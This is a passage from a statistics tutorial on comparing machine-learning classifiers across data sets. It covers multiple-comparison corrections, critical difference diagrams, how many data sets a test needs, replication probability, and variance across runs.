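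Adjusted p-values make the result easier to read. An adjusted p-value is the smallest significance level at which the procedure would reject the hypothesis. For Holm's procedure, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies them by m, m − 1, and so on, and raises any result that is smaller than the one before it to match. The C4.5 values become 0.048, 0.048 and 0.607.

### Using the logical links between pairs

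The hypotheses about pairs constrain one another because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Four classifiers give six hypotheses of equality. If one of them is false, the classifiers fall into at least two groups of equals. A split into three and one leaves three equal pairs, and a split into two and two leaves two, so at most three of the six hypotheses can be true. Holm's procedure still divides α by five at the second step, which allows for five true hypotheses.

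Juliet Shaffer's 1986 procedure divides α by the largest number of hypotheses that could still be true. For four classifiers, the divisors are 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, compared with 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for Holm's procedure. The Bergmann–Hommel procedure applies a Bonferroni test to the equalities in every possible grouping of the classifiers, and rejects a hypothesis only if the test rejects every grouping that contains it.

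García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, compared the procedures on five classifiers and 30 data sets. The classifiers were C4.5, naive Bayes, a nearest-neighbour method (1-NN), a rule learner called CN2, and a Bayesian classifier that they call Kernel. The table gives adjusted p-values for the six pairs in the middle of the list. It omits the two pairs with the smallest p-values, which are significant under every procedure, and the two with the largest, which are above 0.7.

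| Pair | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Shaffer | Bergmann–Hommel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and CN2 | 0.0029 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| C4.5 and 1-NN | 0.0048 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 1-NN and Kernel | 0.0080 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 1-NN and naive Bayes | 0.0101 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| C4.5 and CN2 | 0.0128 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| naive Bayes and CN2 | 0.0247 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.038 |

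Of the ten differences, four are significant with Bonferroni (which García and Herrera call Nemenyi's procedure), five with Holm, six with Shaffer and eight with Bergmann–Hommel. The comparison of C4.5 with CN2 illustrates why Bergmann–Hommel finds more. One grouping in which these two are equal also has naive Bayes equal to both and 1-NN equal to Kernel. It contains four equalities, so its threshold is 0.0125, and it is rejected because the p-value for 1-NN and Kernel is 0.0080. Every other grouping in which C4.5 equals CN2 is rejected too, so Bergmann–Hommel finds their difference significant.

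The Bergmann–Hommel procedure takes a lot of computation because the number of groupings with at least one equal pair grows from 51 for five classifiers to 21,146 for nine. García and Herrera recommend Shaffer's procedure for most work because it is hardly more difficult than Holm's, and Bergmann–Hommel when the differences between classifiers are small.

Their p-values come from mean ranks, and if A and B have equal mean ranks, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. The same argument needs more care with signed-rank tests, which can produce circular results. It holds if "equal" means that swapping two classifiers' columns would leave the distribution of the whole score table unchanged, but not if it means only that the differences between two classifiers' scores are symmetric about zero.

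### A diagram built from two statistics

Many researchers now keep the Friedman test and the mean-rank axis of Demšar's critical difference diagram, but draw the bars from Holm-corrected signed-rank tests on every pair instead of the Nemenyi test. This version of the diagram has no line for the critical difference, because no single difference in mean rank determines which pairs differ significantly.

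The axis uses the ranks from 1 to k, but the tests behind the bars rank the N differences between two classifiers, so the positions and the bars can disagree, as they do even on Demšar's example. *MARS* describes this procedure as still working on the ranks from 1 to k, which is true only of the axis. The table gives exact signed-rank p-values for all six pairs, each computed after dropping the data sets on which the pair ties.

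| Pair | Gap in mean rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Shaffer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 and C4.5+m | 1.143 | 0.0073 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| C4.5 and C4.5+m+cf | 1.179 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+cf and C4.5+m+cf | 0.929 | 0.022 | 0.0125 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+m and C4.5+cf | 0.893 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf | 0.036 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| C4.5 and C4.5+cf | 0.250 | 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

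With the Holm correction, C4.5 differs significantly from C4.5+m but not from C4.5+m+cf, which is farther away on the axis. A bar joining C4.5 to C4.5+m+cf would also cover C4.5+m, so the diagram cannot show both results. The one significant difference also depends on how ties are treated. With Demšar's treatment, its p-value is 0.0085, just above the threshold, so no difference is significant.

Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2017) warned of this pattern in *Simulated Data Experiments for Time Series Classification Part 1* when they adopted the diagram, although it did not occur in their own results. Classifiers can even have the same mean rank and still differ significantly. In the circular example with 48 data sets, all three classifiers have a mean rank of exactly 2. With twice as many data sets in the same proportions, all three pairwise differences would be significant after the Holm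 correction (p = 0.005 for each), and the diagram would show the three classifiers at one point with no bar connecting them.

The current version of *plot_critical_difference*, a function in the Python time series library aeon, starts with the best classifier and extends a bar until it reaches a significant difference. According to its documentation, if the best classifier is significantly better than the second but not the third, the diagram will not show that the best and the third do not differ significantly.

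The function's default setting, "holm", divides α by k − 1 and uses that threshold for every test, which is not Holm's procedure. The default α is 0.1, and the tests are one-sided in the direction that the mean ranks suggest. For four classifiers, this is equivalent to a two-sided threshold of 0.067, eight times the 0.0083 that Holm's procedure uses for its first test at the 0.05 level. With these defaults, the C4.5 example splits cleanly into two groups, the versions that tune m and those that do not. This diagram and one drawn with Holm's procedure would both be labelled "Wilcoxon–Holm", so a paper should state α, the number of tests and whether they are one-sided.

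### Adoption in time-series classification

This combination of tests was in use before the diagram. *An Empirical Evaluation of Similarity Measures for Time Series Classification* (2014) compared classifiers over 45 data sets using signed-rank tests with the Holm correction. In April 2017, Bagnall and colleagues announced that they had stopped using the Nemenyi test but kept the Friedman test and Demšar's axis. *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)* (Large, Lines and Bagnall, 2017) did the same later that year, on 121 general-purpose data sets and 85 time-series ones.

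Dau, Bagnall and colleagues then recommended the procedure to users of the field's standard collection in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018). Hassan Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published *cd diagram*, a program they had used in a 2019 review of nine deep-learning architectures on 85 data sets. It produces the diagram from a table of scores with one command. The default in aeon was at first the Nemenyi test, and a later version changed it to "holm".

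Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, say that many studies in the field use this procedure. They chose not to, partly because they expected the methods they were comparing to perform similarly and thought that ranks would impose a false hierarchy on them.

The diagram is also used in other fields. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (Westerhoff, Atefi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare ways of adapting a trained image model to new classes, with code inspired by the 2019 review.

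### Holm verdicts also depend on the pool

The signed-rank p-value for a pair does not depend on the other classifiers, but its Holm threshold does. For example, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues published p-values for time-series classifiers on 108 data sets. In a pool of MultiROCKET, H-InceptionTime, InceptionTime and ROCKET, replacing ROCKET with ResNet, the weakest classifier in their table, can change the Holm thresholds for pairs of the other three.

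| Threshold | Pool with ROCKET | p-value | Pool with ResNet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0083 | MultiROCKET, InceptionTime | 0.0008 | MultiROCKET, ResNet | ≤ 0.0001 |
| 0.0100 | MultiROCKET, ROCKET | 0.0023 | H-InceptionTime, ResNet | ≤ 0.0001 |
| 0.0125 | MultiROCKET, H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 | InceptionTime, ResNet | 0.0001 |
| 0.0167 | H-InceptionTime, InceptionTime | 0.0489 | MultiROCKET, InceptionTime | 0.0008 |
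| 0.0250 | ROCKET, InceptionTime | 0.1549 | MultiROCKET, H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 |
| 0.0500 | ROCKET, H-InceptionTime | 0.7452 | H-InceptionTime, InceptionTime | 0.0489 |

In the pool with ROCKET, the procedure stops at the third step, so MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime do not differ significantly. In the pool with ResNet, all six differences are significant, including that one. ResNet is so clearly worse than the other three classifiers that its comparisons pass at the strictest thresholds, leaving more lenient thresholds for the remaining pairs. ROCKET performs similarly to H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime, so its comparisons with them still count among the remaining tests and keep the thresholds strict.

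Under Holm's procedure, adding a classifier to the pool only adds tests, so it can make a significant difference nonsignificant but never the reverse. Classifiers that closely resemble those already in the pool are the most likely to do this. Removing a classifier can only have the opposite effect, and replacing one can change significance in either direction.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues measured how often the verdict on a pair of classifiers changes when the other classifiers in the comparison change. They fixed four strong classifiers (DrCIF, HC2, Hydra and MultiROCKET) and added each possible set of four from 19 others in turn, which gives 3,876 pools. Across these pools, the verdicts on the six pairs of fixed classifiers formed four different patterns.

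| Pattern | Number of pools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| i | 123 | 3% |
| ii | 1,876 | 48% |
| iii | 680 | 18% |
| iv | 1,197 | 31% |

No pattern occurs in even half of the pools. The changes are limited, though, because Holm's procedure always rejects the smallest p-values first. The added classifiers can only move the cut-off up or down a fixed list of six p-values. They cannot change which of two pairs has the stronger evidence of a difference, as they can with mean ranks.

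### Whether to correct at all

Benavoli and colleagues insist on controlling the family-wise error rate whichever test a researcher uses for the pairs. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues prefer to control the risk of error for each pair and leave the p-values uncorrected. They point out that two studies can have identical scores for classifiers A and B and still reach different verdicts on that pair because one study compares more classifiers, which makes it hard for a field to accumulate evidence. They also object that a correction reduces false discoveries but misses more real differences, and they see no reason to always prefer that trade.

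Whether to correct the p-values depends on how the researcher arrived at the claim. If she decided beforehand to compare A with B, the number of other classifiers in her table doesn't affect the evidence. If she looked through all the pairs and reported the most striking, an uncorrected p-value exaggerates the evidence. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a matrix that shows an uncorrected p-value for each pair and, by default, highlights those below 0.05. With 24 equally good classifiers, the matrix would cover 276 pairs and highlight about 14 by chance. They advise readers to treat the p-value as a description of how far two sets of scores diverge, not as evidence about new data sets.

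Researchers who do correct must also decide which tests to group into a family. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) compares 62 combinations of document formats with the best single format, and corrects for 62 tests on each performance metric. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) corrects for all pairs of methods on one data set at one subset size. Neither correction covers the whole study. Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false rejection within a family to 5%, so in a paper with 20 families, up to one family would be expected to contain a false rejection.

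A researcher who develops a new algorithm usually tries many variants and publishes only the best, so some of the tests never appear in the paper. Suppose that she tries 20 variants, all exactly as good as the existing method. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would be significantly better in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue that a proper correction would have to include the discarded variants, which is not feasible, and conclude that correcting is probably fruitless. But leaving out the correction makes the p-value even less accurate. It is better to test the chosen variant on data sets that were not used to choose it.

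Their strongest objection is that an author who wants to show that a new algorithm is "not significantly worse" than the best existing one benefits from a strict threshold, and can get one by padding the pool with similar classifiers. To hide a difference with a p-value of 0.001, she needs 11 classifiers, which form 55 pairs and lower the first threshold to 0.0009, provided that no other pair has a smaller p-value. This trick would not work without a correction, although she could still get a nonsignificant result by using few data sets.

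Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. Demšar considers this less suitable because the researcher must decide what rate is acceptable. That objection is weak, since the researcher must also choose a family-wise error rate. In a survey of 780 pairs, a few false rejections among hundreds of correct ones may be acceptable if the test detects more of the real differences.

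An author can print the uncorrected p-value for every pair, whatever correction she chooses. A reader interested in only three of the classifiers can then apply Holm's procedure to the three pairs they form. The aeon library can return the full matrix of uncorrected p-values, and its documentation recommends reporting p-values in a table alongside the diagram.

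## How many data sets the tests need

With too few data sets, a signed-rank test cannot give a significant result even if one classifier wins on all of them. Correcting for multiple comparisons among several classifiers raises the minimum number of data sets, and detecting a realistic difference takes many more than the minimum.

### The smallest possible p-value

The exact signed-rank test gives its smallest p-value when one classifier wins on every data set. Under the null hypothesis, the 2^n sign patterns for n nonzero differences are equally likely, and only two of them have all signs the same. The smallest two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2^n, regardless of the sizes of the wins, and the exact sign test has the same minimum. Dropped ties don't count toward n, so six data sets with one tie count as five.

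The table compares this minimum with the p-value that the normal approximation gives for the same clean sweep.

| Nonzero differences | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact p-value | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| Normal approximation | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.0077 | 0.0051 | 0.0022 |

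With five data sets, the approximation wrongly gives a significant result at the 0.05 level. A continuity correction, which moves T half a point towards its expected value, raises the p-value from 0.043 to 0.059, so the result is no longer significant. From seven data sets on, the approximation makes a clean sweep look less significant than it is.

Demšar's table of critical values for the sign test lists five wins out of five and seven wins out of eight as significant at the 0.05 level, but the exact p-values are 0.0625 and 0.070.

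Some recent papers acknowledge this limit. *Phase-HDC* (Nebli, 2026) proposed a way of training a compact classifier without storing a history of past updates, and compared it with versions of Adam, a standard training rule that stores one. On six image and tabular data sets, Adam at 32-bit precision won every time, by 2.6 to 15.6 points. The p-value was 0.031, the smallest possible with six data sets. With five text collections added, Adam won on all eleven and the p-value fell to 0.001, again the minimum. Nebli points out that a test on six data sets can show at most that the direction of the difference never reverses.

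With six data sets, even one narrow loss raises the p-value to at least 0.0625. In the same study, the new method beat a 6-bit version of Adam by 20 to 45 points on four data sets and lost by 7 and 12 points on the other two. Its average lead was 21.5 points, but the two losses have ranks 1 and 2, so R− is 3 and the p-value is 0.16.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, had only three pairs per comparison, and each pair came from a random seed, not a data set. With three pairs, the smallest possible p-value from the signed-rank test is 0.25, so no effect could have been significant. They report the signed-rank result for completeness and base their conclusions on a t-test, an interval and an effect size.

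### More classifiers, more data sets

Holm's procedure rejects nothing if no p-value passes its first threshold, which is α/m for m tests. With too few data sets, a pair of classifiers cannot pass this threshold even if one beats the other on every data set. The table gives the smallest number of data sets, assuming no ties, on which any pair can be significant at the 0.05 level. The last column applies when the researcher compares only one control classifier with each of the others.

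| Classifiers | Pairs | First threshold | Data sets, all pairs | Data sets, one control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.017 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0050 | 9 | 8 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.0024 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0011 | 11 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.00026 | 13 | 10 |

The minimum number of data sets grows slowly with the number of classifiers because each extra data set halves the smallest possible p-value. Doubling the number of classifiers roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the tests need two more data sets. With the normal approximation, the minimum for ten classifiers is 14 data sets instead of 11.

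*GraphNetz* (2026), a framework for benchmarking neural networks on graph data, compares four models two at a time, which gives six comparisons, and pairs the results by seed. With five seeds, the smallest p-value the signed-rank test can give after Holm's correction is 6 × 0.0625 = 0.375. With ten seeds, the smallest uncorrected p-value is 1/512, and the same ten of 18 comparisons were significant under both the signed-rank test and the t-test. The framework recommends the signed-rank test as the default for small samples, even though it cannot give a significant result with five pairs. The t-test can, but only by assuming that the differences are normally distributed, which cannot be confirmed from five of them.

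At the other extreme, *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of models that predict from tabular data, compares 27 methods on 142 data sets, which gives 351 pairs of methods. With only 14 data sets, a pair would pass the first threshold in Holm's procedure if one method beat the other on all of them. On the full 142, 260 of the pairs differed significantly under Holm's procedure.

### Results from few data sets

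The better classifier seldom wins on every data set. Suppose that B beats A on 75% of all data sets of some kind. On six data sets, B must win all six to be significantly better, which happens 18% of the time. The sign test requires nine wins on ten data sets and 15 on 20, so its power is 24% and 62% respectively. With 44 data sets, its power is 94%.

For the signed-rank test, a rough formula is available if the differences are normally distributed:

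n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (0.955 × d²).

Here d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across data sets, z₁ is the critical value of the normal distribution (1.96 at the 0.05 level), z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%, and 0.955 is the test's efficiency relative to the t-test. The researcher needs about 33 data sets if d is 0.5 and about 205 if d is 0.2. At the first Holm threshold for five classifiers, z₁ rises to 2.81, and she needs about 56 data sets for a d of 0.5. A test on nine data sets, the minimum in the table above, would usually miss such a difference.

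With few data sets, a nonsignificant result is therefore likely whether or not the classifiers differ. *MARS* tells readers to treat two methods as statistically similar if the corrected signed-rank test finds no winner. Under that rule, a researcher using a sign test on ten data sets would call A and B similar about three times out of four, even though B wins on 75% of data sets in the long run. Correcting for comparisons of other pairs would make this mistake more common.

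Significant results on few data sets exaggerate B's advantage. On six data sets, every significant result for B shows it winning 100% of the time, when its true rate is 75%. On 20 data sets, B's average win rate among the significant results is 81%. The size of the difference is exaggerated too, because only samples in which B was lucky pass the threshold. Suppose that the differences are normal with a known standard deviation, and that d is 0.5. A test of the mean on ten data sets is then significant in B's favour about 35% of the time, and the average gain in those cases is about two thirds too large. With 50 data sets, the test is significant 94% of the time, and the average gain is about 3% too large.

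### Demšar's resampling experiment

To see how the tests behave on real score tables, Demšar measured the accuracy of seven classifiers on 40 public data sets by ten-fold cross-validation. The classifiers were three versions of C4.5, another tree learner, two versions of naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour method (kNN). He then simulated comparing two of them on ten data sets by drawing ten of the 40 at random and recording the p-values, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

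Researchers often choose data sets that suit their method, so Demšar added an adjustable bias to the random selection of data sets. The probability of choosing a data set was proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−bd)), where d is the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's on that data set and b is the bias. With b = 0, every data set is equally likely. With b = 15, a data set on which the first classifier is ten percentage points ahead is about 4.5 times as likely as one on which it is ten points behind. Demšar stresses that this is for simulation, and that choosing data sets this way in a real study would be cheating.

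He compared four tests: the paired t-test, the same test on relative differences (each difference divided by the average of the two scores), the signed-rank test and the sign test. For five of the 21 pairs, the table shows how many of the 1,000 draws gave a significant result at the 0.05 level with b = 15.

| Pair | t-test | Relative t-test | Signed-rank | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 and C4.5+m | 154 | 75 | 521 | 157 |
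| C4.5 and naive Bayes | 178 | 181 | 662 | 171 |
| C4.5 and kNN | 151 | 184 | 618 | 110 |
| naive Bayes and kNN | 2 | 1 | 102 | 1 |
| discretized naive Bayes and kNN | 981 | 970 | 999 | 850 |

The signed-rank test rejected most often for all 21 pairs. Its p-values were also lower on average. For C4.5 and C4.5+m, they averaged 0.08, against 0.16 for the t-test and 0.21 for the sign test. Since the t-test is slightly more powerful when differences are normal, Demšar concluded that outliers and other departures from normality are common in such comparisons. He recommended the signed-rank test unless there are many data sets or good reason to expect normal differences, and judged the sign test too weak to be generally useful.

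He also measured whether a test gives the same answer on different draws. The first measure comes from Bouckaert, in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, who had studied repeated experiments on a single data set and advised against sign tests because their results replicated poorly. It is the share of pairs of draws on which the test reaches the same verdict. If a test rejects in r of n draws, this share is

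R(e) = [r(r−1) + (n−r)(n−r−1)] / [n(n−1)].

The second measure, R(p), is 1 minus twice the variance of the p-values. The two measures give opposite results for the signed-rank test. For C4.5 and C4.5+m, its R(e) is 0.50, the lowest value possible, while the t-test and the sign test both have 0.74. The signed-rank test's R(p), however, is 0.98, the highest of the four tests.

R(e) is a poor basis for choosing between tests because it depends only on the number of rejections. It is lowest when a test rejects in half the draws, and a test that never rejects scores a perfect 1. The signed-rank test scored badly on this pair because it rejected in 521 of 1,000 draws. As a description of the experiment, though, the figure is worrying, because two researchers who each drew ten data sets from the same 40 would have agreed on the verdict only half the time. Even that is somewhat optimistic for entirely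 new data sets, since two unbiased draws of ten from 40 share 2.5 data sets on average.

The rejection counts do not strictly measure power, because nobody knows which of these null hypotheses are false. Setting b to 0 removes the deliberate bias from the draw but does not make two classifiers equal. Demšar adds that whether a null hypothesis is false depends on the test, because a t-test concerns the mean difference and a sign test concerns the share of wins. He could have built artificial classifiers with known differences, but he would have had to assume the distributions he wanted to examine.

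A high count of rejections can therefore reflect false positives as well as sensitivity. In Urbano's simulations, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis too often when the differences were skewed and had a mean of zero. Demšar's counts cannot separate that effect from a real advantage over the t-test, so they are good evidence that the choice of test matters on ten data sets, but weaker evidence that the signed-rank test is right more often.

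In similar draws with all seven classifiers, the Friedman test rejected more often than ANOVA when the differences were small, and about equally often once the bias reached around 10. The Nemenyi test rejected more often than its parametric counterpart, and Holm's and Hochberg's procedures gave practically the same results. Test results seemed somewhat less replicable than with two classifiers. Demšar advised using as many appropriate data sets as possible. Extra data sets that resemble the existing ones may help less. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that comparisons of leading language models were about as fragile on all 57 MMLU subjects as on seven.

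### How often a significant result would replicate

*Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* (Berrar, 2024) estimates how likely a significant result is to be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeats the experiment exactly with new random data from the same population. For a comparison on 44 data sets, the estimate is about 75%. The p-value does not give this probability, though many people assume it does. In a 1986 survey of 70 academic psychologists, 60% thought that a p-value of 0.01 meant a 99% chance of another significant result.

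His simplest calculation uses only wins and losses. Suppose A beats B on 29 of 44 data sets, which gives a p-value of 0.0488. If A's true win rate is the observed 66%, the probability of at least 29 wins in another 44 data sets is 57%. But the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 50.1% to 79.5%, and over that range the probability runs from 2.5% to 99%.

For the signed-rank test, Berrar assumes that the observed z is the true effect and that a repetition would give a normally distributed z around it. The probability of replication is then the probability that the new z is above 1.96. An original p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z of 1.96, so the probability of replication is one half. If the new z has a standard deviation of 1, this probability is 73% for a p-value of 0.01 and 84% for 0.003. Berrar argues that the standard deviation is probably not 1 and estimates it by resampling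 the training and test examples of each data set, retraining the classifiers and recomputing z.

Berrar checked the formulas on synthetic data. In the first study, he compared naive Bayes with a support vector machine (SVM) on 20 data sets of 300 to 490 examples. He repeated the experiment 1,000 times with new examples, then did the same with larger and larger data sets, for 21 groups of 1,000 repetitions in all. Larger data sets favoured naive Bayes more, so the p-values fell from group to group. In the third group, naive Bayes won on about 15 of the 20 data sets on average, and 15 wins give a sign-test p-value of 0.041. The sign test was significant in 537 of that group's 1,000 repetitions and the signed-rank test in 778.

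A second study used 44 data sets. Two more studies used ten-fold cross-validation on a single data set and the corrected t-test. One of them compared an SVM with a copy that had access to some of the correct answers. For each study, the table shows the group whose observed replication rate was closest to 95%.

| Comparison | p-value | Estimated rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and SVM, 20 data sets | 0.0027 | 96.6% | 95.7% |
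| Naive Bayes and SVM, 44 data sets | 0.0016 | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| SVM and SVM with some answers, one data set | 0.0043 | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| SVM and random forest, one data set | 0.0025 | 95.6% | 95.9% |

Berrar concludes that researchers who want a 95% chance of replication should aim for a p-value of about 0.003. The signed-rank test cannot produce a p-value that small with fewer than ten data sets.

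Even this threshold is probably too lenient for comparisons across data sets. Berrar's repetitions kept the same 20 or 44 recipes for making data sets and varied only the examples, so they left out the variation between collections of data sets. His win-loss formula, which treats the data sets themselves as a random sample, gives a replication probability of 88% for 32 wins out of 44 (p = 0.0037). The probability passes 95% only at 34 wins (p = 0.0004). The signed-rank formula with a standard deviation of 1 gives a similar threshold of about 0.0003. Berrar acknowledges that his simulations are an ideal case, and that another researcher might choose different data sets or implement the method differently.

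The estimates also assume that the original experiment was typical. In the third group above, 90 of the 1,000 repetitions had 18 wins out of 20. A researcher who got one of these would have a p-value of 0.0004 and estimate the chance of replication at 99%, although the sign test was significant in only about 54% of repetitions. Published results are more likely than others to be lucky, because authors and journals prefer significant findings.

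Nonsignificant results are no more stable than significant ones. If A wins on 24 of 44 data sets, the p-value is 0.65, and the estimated chance that A is significantly better in a repetition is 9%. The estimate rises to 76% if we use the upper end of the confidence interval for A's win rate.

Later work in other fields supports Berrar's warning. In *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) collected results from medicine, economics, psychology and other disciplines and adjusted them for publication bias. In every data set, significance alone did not imply a high probability of successful replication, but it did imply a high probability that the direction of the effect was correct. If the same holds for classifiers, a barely significant result is better evidence of which classifier is ahead than of whether a second study would reach significance.

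## How many runs each data set needs

Demšar's procedure assumes that each score in the table is a reliable estimate, but repeating the run would give a different score.

### What makes a cell vary

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of this variation for neural networks on two image tasks, two text tasks and one task about binding between immune-system molecules. For each source, they trained each network 200 times, changing only that source. The sources were the sample of training and test examples, the initial weights, the order of the examples, random alterations of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also tuned the training settings 20 times, with up to 200 trials each time.

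The sample of examples produced the most variance. The initial weights generally produced less than half as much, and the order of the examples and tuning each produced about as much as the initial weights. Much of the sampling variance comes from the limited size of the test set. The measured accuracy of a classifier whose true accuracy is 90% has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points on 1,000 test examples and 0.3 points on 10,000. The combined variation was about as large as the typical improvement reported for a new method over the previous best.

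Many papers repeat a run with new random seeds but keep one split of the data, which leaves out the largest source of variation. If the variance from the initial weights is 40% of the variance from the split, and the two add up, averaging ten seeds on one split reduces the standard deviation by only about 14%. Because both classifiers use the same split, subtracting their scores cancels the part of its effect that helps or hurts both equally, but not the rest. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend changing as many sources as possible in every run, ideally including the tuning, though repeating it takes a lot of computing. They found that tuning once and varying all the other sources gets closer to this ideal than varying only some of them, with 51 times less computing than tuning for every run.

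Some classifiers need more runs than others because their results vary. A random forest can give a different model each time it is trained on the same data, whereas logistic regression gives the same one. This variation biases the comparison if an author reports the best of several runs instead of their mean. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that taking the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by 0.045 on average and affected 92% of data sets. In a second experiment on 1,965 data sets, the gain for random forests was 0.012 with five seeds and 0.026 with 100, and for logistic regression it was zero. Comparing the best run of one classifier with the mean of another therefore favours the first, and more runs increase the bias.

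### How noise changes ranks

Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.2 percentage points on a data set, and each run's score varies around the classifier's true score with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between one run of A and one run of B then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71. B scores higher with probability Φ(−0.2/0.71), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) uses the same formula for the risk of picking the worse of two research ideas. Averaging n runs of each classifier divides the standard deviation of the difference by √n.

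| Runs of each classifier | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong winner (%) | 39 | 31 | 26 | 19 | 6 |

Using the same splits and seeds for both classifiers helps if it makes their scores rise and fall together. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the probability of picking the wrong winner from one run each falls from 39% to 34%.

The sign test and the mean rank ignore the size of a win, so a wrong winner by 0.1 points counts as much as a right winner by 30. Errors on different data sets also don't cancel out, because noise often reverses narrow wins but almost never reverses large ones. Suppose that A beats B by 0.2 points on 20 data sets and loses by five points on ten others, with the same noise as before. The true mean ranks are 1.33 for A and 1.67 for B. With one run each, A will win only about 12 of its 20 narrow data sets, while B will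 win all ten of its data sets. The expected mean ranks are then 1.59 for A and 1.41 for B, so the order reverses. A regains the lead only with six or more runs each. Many people would prefer B here because its wins are so large, but a mean rank is supposed to count wins regardless of size, and noise makes that count wrong.

The signed-rank test is less vulnerable in this example, because B's ten large wins keep the top ten ranks and each reversal moves a rank of at most 20 from one sum to the other. Its advantage shrinks when all the true gaps are about as small as the noise, because the noise then affects both the signs of the differences and their ranking by size.

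Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured how reducing a score to a yes-or-no result affects the number of seeds needed. He trained two kinds of software agent to find a ball in a small grid world, with 30 seeds each, then tested each trained agent three more times without retraining it. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points in the final success rate. Detecting the same gap from a yes-or-no judgment of whether each agent had "acquired" the task took about 100 seeds, and 76% of the variance in that judgment came from randomness in the evaluation. Researchers can reduce that part of the variance by testing the same trained model more often, which takes much less computation than training more models.

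### Counting runs as data sets

Ten seeds on each of five data sets give 50 pairs of scores, but these pairs are not independent if the claim is about new data sets. A data set that suits A will probably suit it with every seed, so the tenth seed adds much less evidence than a sixth data set would. A researcher may still want to run a signed-rank test on all 50 pairs, because five data sets on their own cannot give a significant two-sided result and 50 pairs easily can.

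Statisticians measure the problem with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance in the differences that lies between data sets. With n runs on each data set, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent pairs by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ,

called the design effect. With ten runs and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 50 pairs are worth about nine independent ones. If A and B are equally good on average over all data sets of that kind, a test of the mean that treats the pairs as independent will still find a significant difference about 40% of the time at the 0.05 level.

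*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimated the design effect for a study of eight tasks with 50 seeds each. The study measured how often a method's sets of candidate answers still contained the right one after the data changed. The intraclass correlation was 0.675 and the design effect was 34.1, so the 400 observations gave about as much information as 11.7 single runs on separate tasks.

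The mistake can also decide a study's result. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) compares two sizes of a penalty for wrong answers, used to choose which checkpoint of a neural network to keep. The experiment covered two image collections, each in an original version and three harder ones, and a third collection added later. With five seeds and two ways of choosing the checkpoint, there were 90 pairs. The planned test on all 90 gave p = 0.017 for each of the study's two scoring rules. But the two ways of choosing draw on the same trained network, so their results are not independent. Averaging the ten differences within each of the eight original combinations of collection and version gave p-values of 0.50 and 0.125. The paper bases its conclusions on these averaged results and keeps the first analysis only as a warning. It acknowledges that even eight is too high a count for a general claim,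 because the combinations come from only two image collections.

### Two sound designs

Demšar's design, which is sound, averages the runs within each data set and tests across data sets. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models can classify rows of a table without labelled examples. For each of five models, they averaged the AUC over up to five runs on each of 24 data sets and subtracted 0.5, the AUC from guessing. They ran a one-sided signed-rank test on the 24 differences, with a Holm correction for the five models. Averaging the runs makes each difference more accurate, but the sample size is still 24.

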